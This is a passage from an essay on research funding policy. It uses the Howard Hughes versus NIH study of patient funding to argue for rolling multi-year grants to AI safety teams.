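The best-known evidence on patient funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy private foundation, with similar scientists who relied mostly on NIH grants. Howard Hughes appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction and is usually lenient at the first renewal. If it ends an appointment, it phases out the money over two years. NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for a project described in advance and depend more on early results for renewal.

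The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They measured how each group's output changed over time, giving more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists.

Howard Hughes appointments were associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The appointed scientists also moved into new topics more often. They had more failures too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. This pattern would be expected if secure funding encourages people to take risks.

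The comparison can't show that longer grants alone made the difference. Howard Hughes also provides more money, prestige and detailed feedback. Its selectors may have spotted promise that didn't show up in publication records, in which case those scientists would have done better anyway. All the scientists in the study were already exceptional, so the results may not apply to an average research group. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer.

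One reasonable objection to long grants is that AI moves much faster than biology did in the 1990s. A five-year grant could keep a team studying a kind of model that companies abandoned in the second year, while a new group with a better idea goes unfunded. Long grants also waste more money when the funder backs the wrong people, and a funder that approves grants in days, as Coefficient sometimes does, will make some mistakes.

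The Howard Hughes terms partly answer this objection because they support a person rather than a fixed project. An AI safety team with the same freedom could drop a question as soon as it became outdated, whereas a team with a narrow one-year grant might have to finish the work it had promised. Freedom doesn't help if the team is weak, so the funder still needs a way to end the grant.

A rolling grant would make private support last. The funder promises three years of support and reviews the team every year. After a good review, the funder adds another year, so the team always has at least two years of funding ahead. If the review is bad, the funder adds nothing, and the remaining money pays for a gradual exit. New groups could start with a single year and move to a rolling grant once they had shown good judgement. Short grants would still be better for tests that soon go out of date.
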